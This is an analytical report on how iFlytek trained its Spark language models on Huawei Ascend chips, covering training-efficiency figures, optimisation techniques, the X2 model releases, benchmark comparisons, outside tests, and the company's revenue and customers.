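Further delays occur when the router sends more tokens to some experts than others, because the chips holding the busy experts fall behind and the rest have to wait. A developer can cap the number of tokens per expert and let the excess skip the layer. Huawei found that this affected about 8 percent of tokens in its large model and worsened learning in tests on a smaller one. It instead predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips during training, which raised the share of the chips' computing speed that went to useful work by a tenth.

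### The two campaigns

According to iFlytek's April 2026 slides, reasoning training on the 910B ran at 30 percent of the speed of an A800 cluster in December 2024 and 84 percent in June 2025. MoE training went from 30 percent in March 2025 to 93 percent in October. Both gains came in many steps, none larger than 12 percentage points. The slides call the starting point for MoE the "out-of-the-box" speed, meaning the speed before iFlytek tuned the software.

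| Speed relative to A800s | Time for a job that takes A800s 30 days | 910Bs needed to match 10,000 A800s |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 days | 33,300 |
| 84% | 36 days | 11,900 |
| 93% | 32 days | 10,800 |

The last column assumes that speed grows in proportion to the number of chips, which is optimistic for large clusters. Even so, better software sped up iFlytek's training about as much as tripling its number of chips would have. The models benefited less than the final figures suggest. iFlytek released the first X1 only weeks after the reasoning campaign began and X1.5 soon after the MoE campaign ended, so much of their training must have run at lower speeds.

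### What the engineers changed

The slides name the techniques without explaining them, but most also appear in Huawei's papers.

**Fused operators** combine several calculations in one routine. Normally each routine reads its input from memory and writes its result back for the next one to read. Fusing them keeps intermediate results on the chip, which is especially useful when memory bandwidth is modest. The server's CPU also has fewer instructions to send, so the Ascend chips are less likely to sit idle waiting for them.

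**Overlapping communication with calculation** hides the time spent moving data. Suppose a matrix multiplication takes 8 milliseconds and sending the result takes 4. Done one after the other, they take 12 milliseconds. If the software splits the job into four parts and sends each part while calculating the next, only the last transfer adds time, and the total falls to 9 milliseconds. iFlytek lists a routine, MC2, that works this way, and Huawei also used it for Pangu Ultra. In MoE training, Huawei also overlaps the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, and says this hides 95 percent of the communication.

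**Moving tensors (arrays of numbers) out of chip memory** makes room for larger models or batches. Training has to keep many intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. The software can store these tensors in the server's ordinary memory and load them back shortly before use. This adds little time if the transfers happen during other work.

**Selective recomputation** saves the same memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later. Discarding all of them would mean repeating the whole forward pass, which adds about a third more arithmetic, so engineers discard results that take up a lot of space but are quick to recalculate.

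**Context parallelism** divides one long text among several chips, which helps with the long chains of thought that reasoning models write. Each token is compared with all the earlier ones, so later parts of the text take more work. If four chips each took a quarter of the text, the last would do seven times as much of this work as the first. The usual remedy is to cut the text into eight pieces and give one chip the first and eighth, another the second and seventh, and so on. This no longer balances the work when several documents share one long sequence, so Huawei divides each document separately.

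Huawei measured how much such changes sped up the training of Pangu Ultra MoE. Recomputation and moving tensors raised speed by 16 percent over the starting point. Overlapping brought the total gain to 29 percent, then reducing delays caused by the ordinary processors brought it to 49 percent, and fused operators brought it to 59 percent. Reducing those delays added the most, 20 percentage points, because it kept the chips supplied with instructions, a problem that has little to do with their rated speed. iFlytek's proportions may differ, since it began with slower software.

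### Figures that do not agree

iFlytek and Liu Qingfeng have given several versions of the improvement:

| Source | Comparison chip | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek, April 2025, on adapting its models to the 910B | A100 | 55% | 85% |
| iFlytek, same call, on general and reasoning models | A100 | 30–50% | 85–95% or more |
| Liu, in the South China Morning Post, 2025 | A800 | 25% | 73% |
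| iFlytek, August 2025, on general and reasoning models | A100 | 30–50% | 85–95% or more |
| Pandaily, November 2025 | Not given | 25% | 84% |
| iFlytek, April 2026, on reasoning models | A800 | 30% | 84% |
| iFlytek, April 2026, on MoE models | A800 | 30% | 93% |

Some of the differences can be reconciled. Optimisation of general models began in 2023 and of reasoning models only in late 2024, so the two could well have started from different points. Liu's 73 percent is also consistent with the slides if it was an intermediate figure before 84 percent. Pandaily treats its figures as a measure of how well X1.5 reasons, but the 84 percent is almost certainly the training speed from the first campaign.

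iFlytek's claims from April 2025 are harder to reconcile with the slides. The company said that month that reasoning models trained at 85 percent or more of the A100's speed, but the slides show them reaching 84 percent of the A800's speed only in June. The A100 has faster links than the A800, so if anything it should be harder to match. Perhaps the April figure covered only part of the process, such as updating the model but not generating answers. The dated figures in the slides are the better guide, though they also come from iFlytek.

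The choice of comparison chip matters most for MoE models, which depend heavily on the links between chips. If an A800 cluster trained such a model 10 percent more slowly than an A100 cluster, 93 percent of the A800's speed would be about 84 percent of the A100's.

### Relative efficiency and chip utilisation

All these percentages compare one cluster with another, whereas model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) measures the share of a cluster's theoretical peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful training calculations.

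The 910B and A800 have almost the same peak speed, so relative efficiency is roughly the Ascend MFU divided by the A800 MFU. If A800s reach 40 percent MFU, 93 percent relative efficiency means 37 percent MFU on Ascend. If poorly tuned A800s reach only 20 percent, it means less than 19 percent. iFlytek has not published the A800 speeds behind its comparison or said how well it tuned the Nvidia software, so nobody can tell how strong the baseline was.

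Huawei's papers give absolute figures. The Pangu Team trained Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips, and raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 43 to 52 percent. That is a gain of 9 percentage points, or 21 percent in relative terms, although the paper describes it as a relative improvement of 9 percent. At the 910B's peak speed and the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, training would take about 112 days at 43 percent MFU and 93 days at 52 percent.

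Pangu Ultra uses all its parameters for every token. For Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei reached 30 percent utilisation on about 6,000 chips, up from 18.9 percent on about 4,000. Even after months of work by Huawei, which designed the chip, the MoE model used a much smaller share of the hardware's speed than Pangu Ultra did. iFlytek's 30 percent is a different measure, its speed relative to A800s before it began optimising.

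### What it cost

iFlytek had estimated in April that its models were two to three months late. In August 2025 it explained to investors that domestic chips add work at several stages: moving code to the new platform, tuning it, and running comparisons to check that the results are right. These checks use computing power as well as time. New algorithms would therefore arrive later, the company said, but would be no worse for it.

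The release dates are consistent with that estimate. R1 appeared on 20 January, and iFlytek claimed to match it three months later, on 20 April. But iFlytek would have needed some of that time on any hardware, because it also had to work out or learn the methods.

The 910B's lack of support for training in 8-bit numbers remained a handicap. iFlytek said a training run still cost about as much as one for DeepSeek-V3, the general model on which R1 is based, and that newer chips should cut the cost considerably. Not having DualPipe, DeepSeek's scheduling method, was probably less serious. Huawei did not use it for Pangu Ultra MoE because it doubles the memory needed for the model's parameters, and instead wrote its own method for overlapping the work.

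iFlytek also gained more hardware during the year. The first phase of Feixing-2, its second large Ascend platform, went into operation in early 2025. The company cited confidentiality obligations in declining to give its size, and told investors in April that computing power was no longer holding it back. On the same call it said that it had reached the leading group of developers with less computing power than its rivals, and that Feixing-2's capacity would arrive gradually.

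## 2026: agent models, open weights and the limits of the 910B

iFlytek released Spark X2 in February 2026, shortly before the Chinese New Year. It told investors that X2 matched the leading international models of the time in ordinary conversation and the very best in mathematics and reasoning, again without giving scores. By then the competition had moved on to agents. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenClaw, an assistant that operates a user's computer, had become popular, and both need a model that can call tools, work on whole software projects and keep track of very long texts. On 29 April iFlytek admitted that the 910B was poorly suited to training such a model.

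### Why agents are hard to train on the 910B

Agents learn by reinforcement learning, as reasoning models do, but each attempt at a task is much longer. The model may read files, run a program, look at the result and try something else, over dozens or hundreds of steps. Engineers call the record of one attempt a trajectory, and training requires very many. According to iFlytek, generating trajectories was about five times slower on the 910B than on Nvidia's H200.

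The H200 has three times the 910B's memory bandwidth, which would explain a threefold gap. iFlytek blames communication between 910Bs, which may account for much of the rest of the gap. The 910B's smaller memory probably hurts too, because every unfinished trajectory takes up space.

A second problem was that the program that writes the trajectories and the one that updates the model should compute matching probabilities for each token, but small rounding differences add up. If the programs differ by 0.1 percent per token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 10,000-token trajectory differ by a factor of about 22,000. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out, leaving a difference of around 10 percent. iFlytek said that some new methods failed to give consistent results, while others were consistent but too slow to be useful.

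The company now estimated that adapting a new method to domestic chips took an extra three to six months. A year earlier, it had estimated that its models were two to three months behind.

### X2-flash

iFlytek's first answer was a small model. X2-flash, released on the day of the April briefing, has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. The company trained it on 910Bs and extended its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, to 256,000 tokens.

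An ordinary model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples this part of the work. X2-flash uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), in which a small component that needs little compute first scores all the earlier tokens, and the model then fully processes only the most relevant. DeepSeek's original version selects 2,048 tokens, less than one percent of a full 256,000-token window. The selected tokens are scattered around the chip's memory, and fetching them efficiently requires special routines that Ascend's software library probably lacked.

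iFlytek combined DSA with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to guess several tokens ahead. When the model later writes text, it can check a few guesses in one pass and keep those that are right. One reading of the parameters from memory then yields more than one token, a particular advantage on a chip with little bandwidth.

Training efficiency rose from 20 percent of an A800 cluster's to 90 percent, but iFlytek marks the second figure as an estimate. It puts the central DSA routine at about 88 percent. The A800 is also a low baseline. The H200 has more than three times its peak arithmetic speed, so if both chips used the same share of their peak, 90 percent of an A800 would be 28 percent of an H200.

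iFlytek reports that the new design generated trajectories at up to twice the speed of one without DSA, or slightly more. An H200 would also run faster with DSA, so this speedup does not halve the fivefold gap. DeepSeek published DSA in September 2025, seven months before X2-flash came out, so the delay here was slightly longer than the three to six months iFlytek gives.

The company said X2-flash beat Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5 (35B-A3B) at agent tasks and coding, and used less than a third as many tokens per task as GLM-5.1, a much larger Chinese model. It said it was concentrating on a model this small because domestic computing power and context length were holding back larger ones.

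### X2.5, X2.6 and the Ascend 950

iFlytek promised a large model for October. It would train this flagship on Huawei's new Ascend 950 and match the industry's most advanced mainstream models. Management described it as an entirely new base model and said the 950 would solve the bandwidth problem that kept the 910B and 910C from training on complex, very long texts.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Parameters | Context window | Access |
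|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2-flash | 29 April | 30B-A3B | 256,000 tokens | iFlytek's platform |
| X2.5-4B and X2.5-1.7B | 1 September | 4B and 1.7B | 1 million | Open weights |
| X2.5 | 7 September | 293B-A30B | 256,000 | iFlytek's platform |
| X2.6 | 22 October | 293B-A30B | 1 million | iFlytek's platform |

X2.6 arrived on time, but 吕 (2026), in *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6，端侧4B小模型本地处理敏感信息*, points out that iFlytek did not say which chip it had used for training. It was probably the 910 series. The company's own slides date the 950DT, the version meant for training, to the fourth quarter of 2026. According to 吕, iFlytek said training X2.6 took two to three months, so it must have started by late August. iFlytek may have used early samples of the 950DT, but it had advertised the 950 for six months and would probably have mentioned them.

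X2.6 has exactly as many parameters as X2.5, released 45 days earlier, and X1.5, released in November 2025. This also makes it look more like a further-trained version of an existing design than the new base model promised in April.

The methods iFlytek described at the launch also worked around limited memory and bandwidth. 澎湃新闻's *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026) reports that the training software allocates chips according to the length of each task, which made training on very long texts about four times faster. Running the model became 4.5 times faster. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at each step, so the servers cache earlier calculations. 华龙网's *从科大讯飞“1024”开发者节 看全国产AI的技术跃迁和落地实践* (2026) reports that the share of requests served from this cache rose from 63 to 95.7 percent, which cut misses by almost nine-tenths. It reports that these gains in running the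 model came on the domestic chips of Feixing-2, but does not identify the chips.

If iFlytek did train X2.6 on 910-series chips, its engineers used software to achieve much of what management had said in April would need new hardware. It is hard to judge how much without test results.

### How long should training take?

At the launch, Liu Qingfeng said that a large model that took others three months used to take iFlytek a year, and that training was now four times faster. That comparison is far less flattering than the company's 84 and 93 percent efficiency figures for 2025. The year may include time spent on failed runs, checks and rewriting software, which an efficiency figure leaves out.

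Liu's "four times" also overstates the gain if it refers to whole models, because iFlytek claims that gain only for very long texts. If work on such texts took up half of a 12-month project, speeding it up fourfold would cut the total to seven and a half months.

Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the amount iFlytek reports for its 4B model, would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, at six per parameter per token. A cluster of 10,000 910Bs, the size of Feixing-1, would need roughly 44 days at 30 percent of peak speed, the rate Huawei's chips reached on the company's own large MoE model, or 67 days at 20 percent.

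The stated two to three months would therefore be enough for the main training run, leaving two to seven weeks for long texts and reinforcement learning. But X2.6 may not have needed that run if it was built on X2.5. The duration is also uncertain, because 界面's *要“用得起”也要“用得好”，科大讯飞为行业重算AI“成本账”* (2026) quotes Liu's figure for X2.6 as two to three training runs, not months.

### Which weights are public?

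Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing power* (2026) reports that iFlytek "open-sourced" X2.6, but mentions neither a licence nor a place to download the model. "Open-sourced" probably refers loosely to the small version, X2.6-4B. 吕 reports that X2.6-4B became available alongside the main model, free for a limited time, and lists prices for using X2.6 through iFlytek's servers.

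It is clearer which X2.5 models are open. 每日经济新闻's *讯飞星火X2.5正式发布，基于全国产算力完成全流程训练及推理* (2026) names only the 4B and 1.7B versions as open, and LLM Reference's *Spark X2.5 293B* (2026) lists the 293B model as proprietary, with its weights unreleased. In early September, iFlytek's SparkLLM team had ten repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, all for the two small models.

This limits what outsiders can check. Training the 4B model on 20 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²³ operations, less than a seventh of the estimate for the 293B model. The 4B model needs no routing between experts and fits on a single chip. Anyone can test it, but the tests show little about the hardest part of iFlytek's work on Ascend.

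iFlytek says people downloaded X2.5-4B 2.56 million times in its first month. The main Hugging Face repository showed 10,661 downloads over a month, so nearly all of the others must have come from elsewhere.

### Inside the 4B model

XHToken's model card, *Spark-X2.5*, is the most detailed technical description of any recent Spark model. It confirms that iFlytek trained the two small models on Ascend clusters. The models have a permissive Apache 2.0 licence and also run on Nvidia hardware.

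The model has three "sliding-window" layers, which cover only the most recent part of the text, for every layer that covers all of it. The sliding-window layers store only that recent part, so at a million tokens the model needs little more than a quarter of the working memory it would otherwise need. This design is simpler than DSA and easier to run on different kinds of chip.

iFlytek followed the 20 trillion tokens of general text with a separate training stage of hundreds of billions of tokens, in sequences of up to a million tokens. It then used reinforcement learning to produce several specialist models, for areas such as programming, reasoning and tool use, and merged their abilities into one model through a method called MOPD, which usually stands for multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In this method, the student model generates its own answers and is trained to match the specialists'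 predictions for each token, so it learns from its own mistakes instead of only copying good examples.

iFlytek compares the result with Qwen3.5 and with Google's Gemma 4:

| Test | Spark X2.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 (calling tools) | 65.1 | 50.3 | 66.1 | 37.4 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 75.1 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 69.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 40.9 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
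| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 41.6 | 38.8 | 53.1 | 44.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 44.4 | 29.4 | 33.8 | 21.9 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 90.7 | 83.0 | 88.2 | 82.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 67.4 | 67.2 | 77.2 | 72.8 |

These are strong results for a model of this size, especially at agent tasks and mathematics. On science questions, which depend more on knowledge, the model is level with Qwen's 4B model and well behind the two larger ones. Its biggest lead, on BrowseComp, deserves some caution because iFlytek appears to have run the rival models itself, and results on that test depend heavily on a model's search tools.

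Spark's 4B model scores higher on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-Bench Verified, although Pro is meant to be harder. All three competitors in the table score 9 to 22 points lower on Pro, and Spark's own 1.7B model drops from 28.3 to 10.4. iFlytek may have trained the 4B model on tasks very similar to those in Pro, or used a different set-up for each test. Either way, its Pro score of 44.4 probably overstates how well it would handle unfamiliar software.

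### Outside tests

Two users tested the small models on standard mathematics questions. Vincebye and SafeAnd's *[HER Hack-Astron #6] Spark-X2.5 Math Reasoning* (2026) found that the 4B model solved 25 percent of a sample from the MATH-500 test and none of 59 AIME problems, but the test cut off every answer at 512 tokens, far too few for a reasoning model. Another user replied with a test on 100 MATH-500 questions that allowed 4,096 tokens, and the model got 74 right. A compressed version got 68 right with that limit and 83 with 8,192 tokens.

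Qwen3.5-4B scored only 29 in the second user's test because it ran out of space on the other 71 questions. It was right on all 29 that it finished. Spark finished 75 and got 74 right. The comparison mostly shows that Spark's reasoning is shorter, which is useful but isn't evidence that Spark is better at mathematics. The same user found that Spark did better at writing short programs, by 70 to 63 percent, and worse on a broad test of knowledge, by 72 to 79.

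Vincebye and SafeAnd also changed the numbers in a set of school-level word problems, and accuracy fell from 60 percent to 1 percent. They suspect memorisation, but the marking software was more likely still checking against the old answers, since rewording the same problems did not affect accuracy.

There seem to be no independent scores for X2.5 or X2.6 at full size. iFlytek says X2.6 is comparable to leading systems on several public tests, and Liu added that it does better in real use than its scores suggest. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came first among open models and third overall on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2's weights are public, so others can test it themselves. X2.6 is much cheaper, at a promotional 3.6 yuan (about $0.54) per million tokens of output compared with $4.40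 for GLM-5.2, but nobody outside iFlytek has shown that it performs at a similar level.

### Is Spark the only one?

iFlytek's slides call Spark the only mainstream model trained entirely on domestic computing power. A footnote defines "mainstream" as having one of China's ten most downloaded chatbot apps or one of the ten largest shares of contracts awarded by tender. At the same briefing, management dropped the qualification and said that no other company in China had really done it.

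The broader claim is wrong. Huawei trained its Pangu models on Ascend chips and published detailed accounts of how. China Telecom says it trained its TeleChat2 models, first released in 2024, wholly on Chinese hardware. China Telecom competes with iFlytek for the same state customers, so it may meet iFlytek's definition of mainstream.

Other cases are less clear. In June, headlines in 每日经济新闻 linked LongCat 2.0, a model with around a trillion parameters from the delivery company Meituan, to domestic computing power, but they don't establish whether Meituan trained it on Chinese chips or only runs it on them. iFlytek, which competes with DeepSeek, says DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips and only adapted it to run on Ascend.

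A team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute has since used Ascend 910Cs for the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Global Times. *里程碑！昇腾910C完成1.6万亿大模型全参数后训练，国产算力跨过最难关* (ITBear科技资讯, 2026) probably describes the same work, and gives the model's size as 1.6 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, adjusting all of them takes at least 200 chips with 128 GB of memory each. Post-training uses far less computation than the original training, so this does not contradict iFlytek's claim. But it does mean that others can now use Ascend chips for a demanding part of training a model more than five times the size of Spark's largest.

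iFlytek is not tied to Huawei either. 界面 reports that it has adapted its training software to chips from Cambricon and Hygon, two other Chinese designers.

### Who pays, and who uses it

State-owned companies are Spark's most important customers. iFlytek says it won more of their language model tenders in 2025 than any other supplier, and that those tenders were worth more than the next five suppliers' combined. Its figures come from commercial databases of public tenders. Liu told China Daily (*Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion*, 2026) that iFlytek supplies over 80 percent of the AI models used in China's energy sector.

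Developers who pay to use the models directly bring in much less. This revenue grew 263 percent in 2025 but only about 70 percent in the first half of 2026. In the first nine months of the year iFlytek spent 3.85 billion yuan on research and development, ten times its direct model revenue for all of 2025. It made a net profit of 22 million yuan in that period, but excluding one-off items it lost 763 million.

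State funds and other investors are helping to cover the cost. iFlytek's half-year summary, 科大讯飞 (2026), reports that the company raised 4 billion yuan in April by selling new shares to 14 buyers. iFlytek had earmarked 2.4 billion of this for computing. The national AI investment fund bought about 850 million yuan of the shares, and a state fund for technology with both military and civilian uses also bought some.

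iFlytek's sales abroad passed one billion yuan in 2025, less than four percent of revenue, and more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026. The company says most countries planning a model under their own control choose Spark on Ascend hardware, but it does not name them. The growth it describes came mainly from developers and schools in South-East Asia and from devices sold in Japan. China Daily's *Chinese AI firms expand South-South local language model cooperation* (2026) reports agreements in Laos, Malaysia and Thailand, and a version of Spark for ten languages, including Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. Liu also tells foreign customers that iFlytek's system can train models on Nvidia's chips as well as Chinese ones, which helps buyers who worry about American penalties for using Ascend.
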